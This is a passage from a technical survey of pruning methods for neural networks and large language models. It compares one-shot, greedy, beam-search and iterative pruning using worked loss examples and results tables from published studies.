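To remove two of the three weights, one-shot scoring selects the two with the lowest scores, $w_1$ and $w_2$, for an expected loss of 1. The actual loss is $\tfrac12(0-2)^2 = 2$, because each weight's score was low only while the other weight was still there. The difference is the cross term $H_{12}w_1w_2 = 1$.

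Re-scoring after the first cut avoids the mistake. Once $w_1$ is gone, removing $w_2$ would raise the loss from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5, while removing $w_3$ would add only 0.605. The second cut therefore removes $w_3$, which brings the loss to 1.105. Retraining between the cuts helps further, since $w_2$ can grow to 2 and bring the loss back to zero before the second cut removes $w_3$.

| Procedure | Weights removed | Final loss |
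|---|---|---|
| One-shot | $w_1$, $w_2$ | 2 |
| Re-score after the first cut | $w_1$, $w_3$ | 1.105 |
| Retrain $w_2$ to 2, then re-score | $w_1$, $w_3$ | 0.605 |

Re-scoring helps only if the first removal changes the remaining scores, and with some common scoring methods it doesn't. After $w_1$ is removed, the slope for $w_2$ is $-1$. The slope term contributes 1 and the curvature term 0.5, which add up to the correct increase of 1.5. Optimal Brain Damage uses only the curvature term, so it would still score $w_2$ at 0.5 and remove it next. The method works properly only if retraining has brought the slope back to zero, as Le Cun and his co-authors intended. Retraining moves $w_2$ to 2, and the curvature term then gives the correct increase of 2.

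Magnitude scores fail here too, because 1 is less than 1.1 whether or not $w_1$ has been removed. Wanda scores also fail if the inputs are of equal size, because removing one weight changes neither the size nor the input of another weight in the same matrix. Without retraining, repeated Wanda scoring can therefore reflect interactions between components but not within a single matrix.

### Greedy pruning, step by step

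Greedy pruning applies the re-scoring in this example to a whole model. To remove $n$ of $N$ components:

1. Start with the intact model.
2. For each remaining component, remove it temporarily and measure the loss on the calibration data.
3. Permanently remove the component whose removal gave the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the pruned model until $n$ components are gone.

The first round needs $N$ evaluations of the model, the second $N-1$, and so on:

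$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(N-k)$$

Removing 8 of 32 layers by greedy search takes 228 evaluations. One-shot scoring with the same measurement takes 32, and trying every possible set of eight would take about 10.5 million. *SLEB* (2024) uses greedy search to prune language models one whole transformer layer at a time, recomputing the redundancy of each remaining layer after every removal.

A formula can replace the trial removals in step 2, so that one pass over the calibration data scores every component and $n$ cuts need only $n$ passes. Another way to reduce the work is to compute the interactions once and store them. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores each unit by the error its removal would add, given the units already removed, and after each cut it only updates the scores of the remaining units. For $k$ cuts among $d$ units in a layer, the work grows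 with $kd$ instead of $k^2d$. However, the stored interactions describe the error in that layer's output, so they don't account for how later layers respond.

### Layer collapse

Re-scoring also helps prevent layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while many remain in others. If each layer feeds only the next, no signal can then pass through the network. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) traces the problem to a conservation law in gradient-based scores and introduces SynFlow, an iterative method that avoids it.

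SynFlow scores a weight by the total strength of the paths that run through it from the network's input to its output. A path's strength is the product of the absolute values of its weights. Every path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Weights in larger layers therefore have lower scores on average, because more of them share that total.

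If a layer with 100 weights and a layer with 900 each have scores that add up to 9, their average scores are 0.09 and 0.01. When scores vary little within each layer, a one-shot cut of 90% removes all 900 weights in the larger layer and breaks the network. With smaller cuts and re-scoring after each one, the two layers' totals stay equal, so the larger layer's average rises as the layer shrinks. Once it has 100 weights left, the averages match, and further cuts fall on both layers.

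SynFlow was designed for untrained networks and tested on image classifiers at sparsities of up to 99.99%. Transformers are less fragile when a whole block is pruned away, because each attention block or MLP adds its output to the hidden state, which passes on even if the block contributes nothing. Global ranking can still empty a block, however, and the model then loses whatever that block did.

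### Weights that cancel, and beam search

Greedy pruning never undoes a removal, and it never makes a damaging removal so that a later one will do little damage. Both limitations matter when weights cancel each other's effects.

Suppose the weights $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ connect the same input to the same output, so their contributions cancel. Their part of the loss is $\tfrac12(a+b)^2$. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the cross term $ab$ is $-1$. For two independent weights, $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.95$, removing $c$ alone raises the loss by $\tfrac12 c^2 = 0.405$, and removing $d$ alone raises it by $\tfrac12 d^2 \approx 0.451$.

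When removing two weights, greedy pruning starts with $c$, because removing it alone raises the loss least. Removing $d$ next would bring the loss to 0.856, while removing $a$ or $b$ would bring it to 0.905, so greedy pruning removes $d$. Removing $a$ and $b$ instead of $c$ and $d$ would not have raised the loss.

Something similar happens in real models. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev et al., 2024) reports that removing a set of attention and MLP blocks from Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 188, while removing the same blocks and several more raised it only to 24.

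Beam search keeps several partly pruned models instead of one. The number it keeps, $b$, is the beam width:

1. Try removing each component from the intact model, and keep the $b$ pruned models with the lowest loss.
2. From each of these, try removing each remaining component.
3. Discard duplicates, since removing $c$ and then $d$ gives the same model as removing $d$ and then $c$.
4. Keep the $b$ models with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 2 until each has lost $n$ components. Return the best.

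In the example, a beam of width two keeps the model without $c$ and the model without $d$, and still ends at 0.856. A beam of width three also keeps either the model without $a$ or the model without $b$, and the next round extends it to the free pair.

The number of evaluations is at most

$$N + b\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(N-k)$$

Beam search with a width of one is greedy pruning. With a width of five, removing 8 of 32 layers takes up to 1,012 evaluations. Measured running times are consistent with the formulas. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, which takes 32 evaluations with one-shot scoring, 203 with greedy search and up to 887 with a beam width of five. The runs took 551, 3,223 and 13,869 seconds respectively, or roughly 16 seconds per evaluation.

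Si and colleagues shorten step 2 when they prune unsafe behaviour. They re-score the components of each kept model and try removing only the top $b$, which gives at most $b^2$ new versions per round. A beam of five gives at most 25, regardless of how many components the model has.

Beam search assumes that a good large set of removals can be built by adding to a good smaller one. *CoMFLP* (2023), which uses beam search to remove layers from speech-recognition models, starts from this intuition. Beam search can find the cancelling pair only if the beam is wide enough to keep a model with just one of the pair removed. If removing any one of a hundred independent weights raises the loss by less than 0.5, the beam needs a width of 101. A wider beam can still do worse, because models that look good halfway through can displace the one that greedy search would have followed to a better result.

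Swapping can undo earlier cuts. Yu and colleagues start with a full set of weights removed and repeatedly exchange a removed weight for a kept one whenever this lowers the estimated loss. If the search starts with $c$ and $d$ removed, it also gets stuck, because any single swap gives a loss of at least 0.905. If it starts with $a$ and $c$ removed, one swap reaches the pair that can be removed without raising the loss. They run the search from a varied pool of starting sets, which makes it more likely that at least one start leads to a good set.

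### What is proved about greedy selection

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) proved that greedy selection gets within a constant factor of the best possible result for a broad class of objectives. These objectives are weakly submodular, meaning there is a limit on how much more a group of items can add together than its members add separately.

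*Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) applies this to choosing which neurons to keep in a layer. The objective $F$ measures how much of the next layer's original output the kept neurons can reproduce after its weights have been refitted. The greedy choice $\hat{S}$ satisfies

$$F(\hat{S}) \ge (1-e^{-\gamma})\,F(S^*)$$

where $S^*$ is the best set of the same size and $\gamma$ measures how closely the condition holds. At $\gamma = 1$, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best value, at 0.5 at least 39%, and at 0.1 only about 10%. The paper's lower bound on $\gamma$ shrinks as neurons become more alike. If two have identical activations and the bound covers them both, it is zero and guarantees nothing.

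Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, prove bounds on the loss of a greedy method for two-layer networks. The method starts with an empty network and repeatedly adds the neuron that lowers the loss most. After $n$ steps, the gap between the loss and the best achievable with a weighted average of all the original neurons is at most proportional to $1/n$. If the original network is large and varied enough to fit its training data even with slightly altered labels, the loss itself is at most proportional to $1/n^2$. The method can add the same neuron more than once. *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out that this has the same effect as changing the neuron's output weight, so it is a mild form of training.

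These theorems concern methods that add neurons and adjust the weights to some extent. Greedy pruning of language models usually deletes components and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the cancelling-pair example, the best loss is 0 but greedy pruning ends at 0.856, so no constant-factor guarantee on the loss can hold for that procedure without further conditions.

Adding weights greedily would have solved the same example. The loss is 0.856 with all four weights removed, 0.405 after restoring $d$, and zero after also restoring $c$, which leaves $a$ and $b$ out. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy from adding than from deleting in several image classifiers. Greedy addition is harder to apply to a language model, because the search would start with no layers and make its early choices among models that barely work. Adding 24 of 32 layers would also take 492 evaluations, compared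 with 228 for deleting eight.

### How far layer errors add up

Many ways of dividing the pruning budget assume that a lower sum of layer errors means a better model. Sieberling and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of layers from Llama-3-8B. For sets of two, the average perplexity after removing each layer separately strongly predicted the perplexity after removing them together. The relation weakened for sets of four and six. Similarity-based scores, tested on sets of eight, ten and twelve, became much less reliable as the sets grew.

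Their search method, also called EvoPress, starts with a configuration of the right total size. It makes many copies and changes each with one to three random swaps, where a swap prunes one part more and another part less. Because a copy can have more than one swap, the search can sometimes jump from $c$ and $d$ straight to $a$ and $b$. EvoPress first tests every copy on a small amount of text, and only the best go on to longer tests. The winner replaces the current configuration if it does better. In a test with 8,008 possible configurations, few enough to check them all, EvoPress found the best one after 56 evaluations.

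On Llama-2-7B, Sieberling and colleagues compared it with SLEB and with BlockPruner, a greedy method that removes attention and MLP blocks separately. The figures are perplexity on web text, with search time in brackets. The intact model's perplexity is 6.40.

| Share removed | SLEB | BlockPruner | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7.71 (70 min) | 7.88 (100 min) | 7.61 (58 min) |
| 25% | 10.21 (122 min) | 11.31 (152 min) | 10.06 (44 min) |
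| 37.5% | 17.29 (159 min) | 19.41 (185 min) | 16.09 (53 min) |
| 50% | 51.30 (184 min) | 52.28 (208 min) | 34.20 (31 min) |

BlockPruner removed about one percentage point less than the others in three of the four rows. The gap between greedy and evolutionary search is small for light cuts and large at 50%, as expected if interactions grow with the size of the cut. But SLEB and EvoPress differ in more than their search method. EvoPress is designed to match the original model's output probabilities, while SLEB has a different objective and can remove only whole layers. At 25%, SLEB did better on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 9.45 against 10.31.

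EvoPress has a convergence proof, but only for objectives in which every component contributes independently, so it is of little use for understanding interactions. For such objectives, ranking the components once would be enough to find the best answer. Sieberling and colleagues argue that real models are close enough to this independent case for a search by small swaps to work well.

A follow-up, *EvoESAP* (2026), found a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. It keeps the ranking of experts within each layer fixed and searches for how many to remove from each layer. For one model, ERNIE, with experts ranked by how often the model uses them, the search improved maths results over removing the same number from every layer, by 1.4% when a quarter of the experts were removed and by 9.5%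 when half were.

The most direct measurements come from Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They divided four models into groups of two adjacent layers and tested every possible removal of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models. This let them compare each search method's choice with the best possible one. They also measured the gap between the actual rise in loss and the sum of the rises from removing each group alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gap averaged 7% of the rise when two groups were removed and 25% when six were. In Qwen3-1.7B, it grew from 21% to 50%.

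Two patterns account for much of the interaction between removals. A few groups, usually including the first ones, are critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubles perplexity. Removing two critical groups does less damage than the sum of removing each alone, because the model has already failed after the first removal. Removing two non-critical groups that are close together does more damage than the sum. This extra damage shrinks with distance and is close to zero beyond about ten layers.

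The groups that seem to do the least damage when removed one at a time tend to sit next to each other, so one-shot scoring removes an almost unbroken run of layers. With four groups removed this way, perplexity was 33% above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma-3-4B. SLEB's greedy search found the exact optimum in 13 of 20 combinations of model and cut size. In three of its seven misses, it had removed early on a group that the best solution keeps, and its result was one shift away from the optimum.

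Adding pairwise terms to the single scores does not necessarily help. Su and colleagues tried this with interactions measured from actual removals, and the sets it selected were at least 189 times worse than the optimum. Critical groups caused this failure. Suppose removing any one of them raises the loss by 8, and removing any two raises it by 9. Each pair then has an interaction of $-7$. For four groups, the pairwise model predicts a loss change of $4\times 8 - 6\times 7 = -10$, an improvement, even though removing them severely damages the language model.

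Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, also use only pairwise terms, but estimate them from gradients of the intact model. Their approximation of the Hessian never predicts that removing layers will lower the loss, so it cannot make this mistake. With half of the 80 layers removed from Llama-3.3-70B, the model pruned by their method scored about 23 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions, than one pruned by a one-shot method based on layer similarity. But when they removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and briefly retrained it, a lower-ranked set of removals did better on several benchmarks than the set predicted to be best.

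The best cut also depends on what happens to the remaining weights. Su and colleagues tested a repair that replaces each run of removed layers with one linear map, much as $w_2$ compensated for the loss of $w_1$ in the first example. A single map can absorb the interaction within a run, so the best choice changes from several scattered pieces to one long run, sometimes with a second run beside it. With six groups removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the set that was best without repair had a perplexity of 84.2, which repair lowered to 44.1. The set chosen for use with repair reached 35.1.

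### Backup components and layers that correct each other

Some components change what they do when another is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could otherwise explain the effect.

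Suppose component B does nothing while component A works, and takes over when A is gone. Each seems safe to remove on its own, so one-shot pruning may remove both and lose the ability they support. Cross terms computed on the intact model would not help, because small changes to A leave B inactive. Only running the model again without A shows that B now matters.

The same backup causes the opposite problem when the goal is to remove a behaviour. A one-shot cut removes A but leaves B, because B had a low score, so the behaviour survives. Re-scoring the pruned model on examples of the behaviour can find B.

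Later layers may also reduce errors without taking over any specific function. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) reports that later layers steadily reduce the error that pruning introduces, and that some layers do this better than others. It therefore recommends accounting for this ability when setting each layer's sparsity.

Layers also interact in the intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the hidden state in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$ (where $-1$ means exactly opposite directions). The correction was larger when the previous layer's contribution was larger.

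Although this resembles the cancelling weights $a$ and $b$, which can be removed together with little harm, Su and colleagues found that removing neighbouring layers together is harmful outside the critical groups. The two findings are compatible because a cosine of $-0.2$ means that only about a fifth of a layer's contribution, measured by length, points against its neighbour's, so most of what the two layers write does not cancel.

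Su and colleagues also tested whether backup explains the extra damage from removing neighbours. The share of a removed contribution that later layers restored hardly predicted the size of the interaction (rank correlation 0.17, against 0.72 for distance). Kim and colleagues attribute interactions to the unfamiliar inputs that later layers receive after a removal. But when Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with its average contribution, which should make those inputs more familiar, the interaction remained. The only explanation with some support was that nearby layers compute similar things, as $w_1$ and $w_2$ do. It held in two of the four models, weakly in a third and not at all in Gemma.

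### Better search and better models

A search method minimises the loss on its calibration text, which may not keep the loss low on other text. Kim and colleagues compared seven search methods on three models with about eight billion weights. The table shows perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B after each method removed nine layers, using web text from C4 for calibration. LAMBADA is a set of passages from novels.

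| Search | C4 | Wikipedia text | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 22.71 | 20.85 | 41.02 |
| Greedy | 21.71 | 34.77 | 93.28 |
| Beam, width five | 21.28 | 17.88 | 37.35 |

Greedy search beat one-shot scoring on C4 but did much worse on the other two evaluations. Beam search was best on all three, though the size of its lead over greedy search on C4 did not predict the size of its lead on the others.

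Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven layers removed, and with commonsense questions in place of web text for calibration. Beam search took four times as long as greedy search but did not improve accuracy in any of the twelve combinations of model, cut size and calibration data. The two methods gave the same result in six combinations. In the other six, the model from beam search had lower average accuracy on question-answering tasks, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Each setting used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

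## One-shot and iterative pruning compared for compression

One-shot and iterative pruning are easiest to compare without retraining, because they then differ only in that iterative pruning recomputes importance scores between steps. Many studies also retrain the model between pruning steps, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### One step or many, without retraining

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of one-shot and iterative pruning without retraining. Their method, GISP (global iterative structured pruning), ranks attention heads and MLP neurons globally, as described earlier. It can remove all the chosen structures at once or the same number at each of many steps. The table gives Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The unpruned model scores 12.19 in their setup. The last column uses their standard setting of 112 steps.

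| Share removed | Wanda, uniform | Global ranking, one step | Global ranking, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.71 | 17.93 | 17.01 |
| 30% | 35.43 | 26.99 | 24.27 |
| 40% | 51.85 | 53.45 | 34.54 |
| 50% | 81.47 | 159.47 | 64.07 |

Pruning in many steps gives lower perplexity than a single global cut, by about 5% when 20% of the model is removed, 10% at 30%, 35% at 40% and 60% at 50%. At 50%, splitting the cut into 32 steps achieves most of the gain, lowering perplexity by 92.82 points to about 66.7. Using 112 steps lowers it by less than three more points.

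A single global cut loses its lead over uniform Wanda at about 40%. This may be because global ranking can remove nearly all of a component's weights, so misleading scores do more harm as the cut grows. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a large single cut risks removing weights that still matter. They didn't run a uniform method in many steps, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of pruning in steps is specific to global ranking.

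The stepwise cuts remove more from later layers than from earlier ones, and more from MLPs than from attention. Even when 50% of the model has been removed, roughly the first half of the attention layers remain almost intact.

The accuracy results for Llama-2-13B with half the model removed are less favorable to GISP. Accuracy is averaged over seven question-answering tasks, on which the unpruned model scores 69.2%.

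| Method | Perplexity | Accuracy, calibrated on web text | Accuracy, calibrated on task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 86.34 | 48.7% | 40.9% |
| Wanda | 64.17 | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| OWL | 65.28 | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| FLAP | 66.38 | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GISP | 42.07 | 48.7% | 57.5% |

With web text for calibration, GISP has by far the lowest perplexity and shares the lowest accuracy with LLM-Pruner. It needs examples from the tasks themselves to come out on top, and even then it beats FLAP's web-text result by less than a point. Its 57.5% also depends on a different score,

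$$S = \left|\,(g^{+} - g^{-})\,W\,\right|$$

where $g^{+}$ is the gradient of the loss on correct answers and $g^{-}$ the gradient on wrong ones. A weight scores highly if removing it would change the gap between the two, which is what decides a multiple-choice question. With the ordinary loss on the same examples, GISP reaches 55.7%. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the one-step version, so nobody can tell from their data whether the extra steps help accuracy at all.

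Wang and colleagues justify their method's long run time (126 minutes, against seven for four Wanda models) on the grounds that one run yields usable models of many sizes. The intermediate models have about the same perplexity as models from separate runs aimed at each size, and a user only has to store the order in which the structures were removed. This is a clear advantage over Wanda, which needs a new run for every size. The advantage over one-step global ranking is smaller, because a user can cut the same ranked list at 20%, 30% or 40% and get several models from a single round of scoring. With light pruning, the perplexity of those models would be only slightly worse.

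### Whole layers and seven scoring rules

A May 2026 study, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested repeated scoring with much larger units. Its main score is the accuracy a model loses when one layer goes:

$$\text{relevance}(l) = 1-\frac{\max(A_{-l}-r,\;0)}{\max(A-r,\;0)}$$

Here $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly with a layer and 57% without it, the layer's relevance is $1 - 32/40 = 0.2$. Relevance is negative when the model does better without the layer, which sometimes happens.

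The study compared one-shot removal with iterative removal, which greedily removes one layer at a time. With a quarter of Mistral-7B's layers gone, its accuracy on a set of maths problems was 0.22 after one-shot removal and 0.44 after iterative removal. The two methods removed different layers. At the start, several layers appeared harmful, and one-shot pruning would have removed them together. After the worst of these was removed, others became neutral or useful, and a previously moderately important layer became essential.

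Hinostroza and colleagues then pruned Llama-3-8B separately for each of eight benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions for calibration.

| Benchmark | Unpruned | One-shot | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2% | 42.2% | 49.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 81.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | 82.0% | 52.2% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 65.1% | 53.2% | 63.0% |
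| OpenBookQA | 44.8% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| PIQA | 81.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| WinoGrande | 73.6% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Average | 70.0% | 60.6% | 67.5% |

One-shot pruning did slightly better on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The OpenBookQA gap is two questions out of 500 and the PIQA gap is about as small, so only the three-point gap on HellaSwag needs explaining. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that the training questions may differ from the test questions. Greedy selection can also miss the best set of layers, whether or not the scores are recomputed. On BoolQ, a yes/no test, the one-shot model scores close to chance. Excluding BoolQ cuts iterative pruning's average lead by more than half, from 6.9 points to 3.3.

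The same study ran six other scoring rules in both versions, again removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B. These are averages over the eight benchmarks.

| Scoring rule | One-shot | Iterative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 60.6% | 67.5% | +6.9 |
| Change in the model's final output (norm) | 53.1% | 59.5% | +6.4 |
| Change in the model's final output (cosine) | 51.8% | 57.6% | +5.8 |
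| First-order (weight times gradient) | 49.0% | 52.4% | +3.4 |
| Change in output probabilities (divergence) | 54.7% | 57.4% | +2.8 |
| Similarity of a layer's input and output | 59.9% | 59.5% | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 55.5% | 54.9% | −0.6 |

Recomputing the scores between removals doesn't help when layers are ranked by comparing their inputs and outputs, because the scores barely change. Removing a layer doesn't affect the layers before it, and in these experiments the scores of later layers rose only slightly. The second ranking is therefore almost the same as the first, so iterative and one-shot pruning produce nearly the same model. The perplexity result is harder to explain, because perplexity depends on the whole model and should reflect interactions between layers.

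Results from both studies suggest that repeated scoring ties a model more closely to its calibration data. When Hinostroza and colleagues calibrated on web text instead of benchmark questions, iterative pruning by lost accuracy averaged 50.2% on the eight benchmarks, while the simple input-output comparison averaged 59.7%. GISP had the same weakness on Llama-2-13B when calibrated on web text. Neither study reports results for a one-shot version of the same rule under those conditions, so the link to repeated scoring remains a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that greedy search can do well on its calibration text and badly elsewhere.

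### Constant and geometric schedules

Someone who retrains between cuts also has to choose between the constant and geometric schedules introduced earlier. To remove a share $p$ of the weights in $n$ steps, the geometric schedule needs to remove this fraction $r$ of the remaining weights each time:

$$(1-r)^n = 1-p, \qquad r = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

For an 80% cut in four steps, $r$ is 33.1%.

| Step | Constant: share of original weights | Constant: share of remaining weights | Geometric: share of original weights | Geometric: share of remaining weights |
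|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 22.2% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 33.3% | 14.8% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 9.9% | 33.1% |

The constant schedule removes the same number of weights at each step, so its last cut is the harshest, removing half of a network that has already lost 60% of its weights. The geometric schedule removes more at the start, when the network has more weights to spare. In August 2025, Janusz and colleagues compared the two and found the geometric schedule better in most cases, especially at high sparsity. Their printed formula for it divides $p$ by the number of steps, which would leave 41% of the weights after four steps instead of 20%. This is probably a mistake, because their written description, in which the steps add up to the target, agrees with the formula for $r$.

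### Retraining after every cut

Most of the networks that Janusz and colleagues pruned were image classifiers. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and EfficientNet V2-S) and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures. They also pruned a ResNet-18 trained on the larger ImageNet. The only language model they pruned was TinyStories-33M, which has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. They mainly used magnitude as the scoring rule, with first-order and second-derivative scores as checks.

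When pruning whole channels, Janusz and colleagues set the share removed from each layer by hand to prevent layer collapse. They retrained with early stopping, which ends training once validation accuracy has failed to improve for a set number of passes through the data (the "patience"), and kept the best version. Some earlier work retrained for a single pass after each step of iterative pruning. Janusz and colleagues found that such short, fixed retraining limited iterative pruning's performance, so older comparisons may have been unfair to it.

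One-shot pruning with early stopping generally did better below about 80% sparsity, and iterative pruning did better above it. Compared with one-shot pruning, iterative pruning did better on the vision transformer than on the convolutional networks.

In the equal-budget comparison, the budget included every pass through the data during retraining. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, one-shot pruning was more accurate at every budget for cuts of up to 80%, and geometric iterative pruning was more accurate for larger ones. One-shot pruning probably does better on smaller cuts because it uses its whole budget to retrain the network it will keep, while iterative pruning uses part of its budget to train weights that it later deletes. After a very large cut in a single step, the network may be too damaged for retraining to repair.

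Pruning in more steps did not always help. On ResNet-18 at 88% sparsity, very small and very large steps gave worse accuracy than medium ones, and setting patience too high could also reduce accuracy. But without retraining, GISP's extra steps did not visibly worsen perplexity, though they took more time.

The scoring rule mattered too. With second-derivative scores, a single large cut reduced accuracy sharply. Janusz and colleagues explain that such a cut changes the shape of the loss so much that the curvatures measured beforehand no longer describe the pruned network. Above 90% sparsity, all the rules gave similar results with iterative pruning, so the researchers recommend plain magnitude there because it takes the least computation to recompute.

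Their account of the language model is confusing. They write that TinyStories-33M follows the usual pattern, in which one-shot pruning does better for light cuts. But they also write that one-shot pruning made the model worse after removing only 10–20% of its weights, while its perplexity improved as iterative pruning went on. If so, iterative pruning did better even for light cuts. They take the improvement as a sign that the model had many redundant weights. A simpler explanation is that each iterative step included more training on the same stories. They can't rule this out for the language model because their equal-budget figures are for ResNet.

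Janusz and colleagues also propose a hybrid schedule that removes most of the target in one large cut, retrains for a long time, and finishes with small, shrinking cuts and short retraining. For an 80% target, one of their settings removes 60% of the original weights at once, then about 7.2%, 6.7% and 6.2%. On ResNet-18, the hybrid performed best at nearly every sparsity. However, they tried six to twelve hybrid settings for each target, and picking the best of that many runs gives a method some advantage over one with fewer runs.

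### Two 2024 studies that favoured a single cut

Two 2024 studies of language models recommended against iterative pruning and are still cited for that, but their results are more mixed than the recommendation suggests.

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA pruned Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion weights, to make a family of smaller models called Minitron. They retrained the pruned models by distillation, in which the pruned model is trained to match the original model's output probabilities.

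Their first test changed only how often they scored importance. They reduced the hidden size from 6,144 to 4,096 in one, two or four rounds, with no training between rounds, and then retrained each pruned model on 1.8 billion tokens. Before retraining, the validation losses were 5.43, 5.55 and 5.24, or perplexities of roughly 230, 260 and 190. After retraining, all three models had a loss of 1.92, or a perplexity of about 6.8, so the advantage of four rounds had disappeared.

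A second test removed 16 of the 32 layers. The iterative version took out one layer at a time and retrained on 1.8 billion tokens after each removal. The one-shot version removed all 16 at once and then retrained on the same total, about 30 billion tokens. The one-shot model was more accurate. When the iterative version began to fail, Muralidharan and colleagues quadrupled its retraining from the 26-layer model onwards, for a total of 86.4 billion tokens. It still did worse than the one-shot version.

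This result is strong evidence about retraining in stages, but weak evidence about re-scoring. The layers were ranked by how much each one's output differs from its input. In the Hinostroza study, this kind of score barely changed after removals, so re-scoring probably had little to add. The iterative version also spent much of its training on layers it was about to delete.

In a third test, Muralidharan and colleagues reduced the hidden size, retrained for 250 steps, then pruned neurons and heads and retrained for another 150 steps. Pruning all three at once and retraining for 400 steps gave a lower loss.

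The fourth test gave the opposite result. It compared pruning the 15-billion-weight model directly to about four billion weights with first pruning it to about eight billion, retraining it, and then pruning it to about four billion.

| Route to 4 billion weights | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from 15 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| By way of 8 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

Pruning first to the 8-billion-parameter model and then to the final size gave an MMLU score 4.6 points higher than pruning directly to the final size. Each final model was retrained on 100 billion tokens, but the intermediate model had already been retrained, so part of the gain may come from that extra training. A company that wants both sizes would do that training anyway. The paper's recommendation against iterating therefore applies to repeated scoring, and the paper also recommends pruning from the model closest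 in size to the target.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, removed a quarter of the layers from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They either removed the last layers or chose layers by first-order scores. They retrained the models with either LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, or "partial" fine-tuning, which updates only the output head and the last three remaining layers. The figures are average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

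| Model and retraining | Layers chosen by | One-shot | Three or four layers per step | One layer per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoRA | Position (last) | 52.7% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama, LoRA | First-order score | 48.0% | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Gemma, LoRA | Position (last) | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, LoRA | First-order score | 50.7% | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama, partial | Position (last) | 58.1% | not tested | 58.6% |
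| Llama, partial | First-order score | 57.0% | not tested | 37.5% |

Iterative pruning does better in six of these ten comparisons and worse in four. Several of the gaps are too small to be meaningful, since sampling error alone is about 0.4 points on each average. Lu and colleagues conclude that iterating has no benefit once the extra computation is taken into account. That is a fair conclusion for a practitioner, but it would be too strong as a claim about accuracy alone.

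The rows that choose layers by position isolate the effect of the extra fine-tuning in iterative pruning, though the paper doesn't mention this. Removing the last eight layers one at a time leaves the same layers as removing them together, so re-scoring plays no part. The stepwise versions fine-tune after every cut, so removing one layer per step takes eight rounds of fine-tuning instead of one. In Llama, the extra rounds added less than two points with LoRA and about half a point with partial fine-tuning.

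The worst result in the table, the fall from 57.0% to 37.5%, is more likely to come from the choice of layers than from too much training. Lu and colleagues suggest that too much training makes a model forget what it knew, but the model in the row just above had the same number of fine-tuning rounds and lost nothing. They computed the first-order scores on only ten passages of 128 tokens each, which makes the scores unstable. In a separate test, the pruned Llama averaged about 36% with ten passages and 55% with thirty. Repeating such unreliable scoring eight times increases the risk of removing an important layer.

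### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what changed between the one-shot version and the iterative version.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Number of steps only | Iterative better, by far more at 40–50% |
| Hinostroza and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Number of steps only | Iterative better for five of seven scoring rules |
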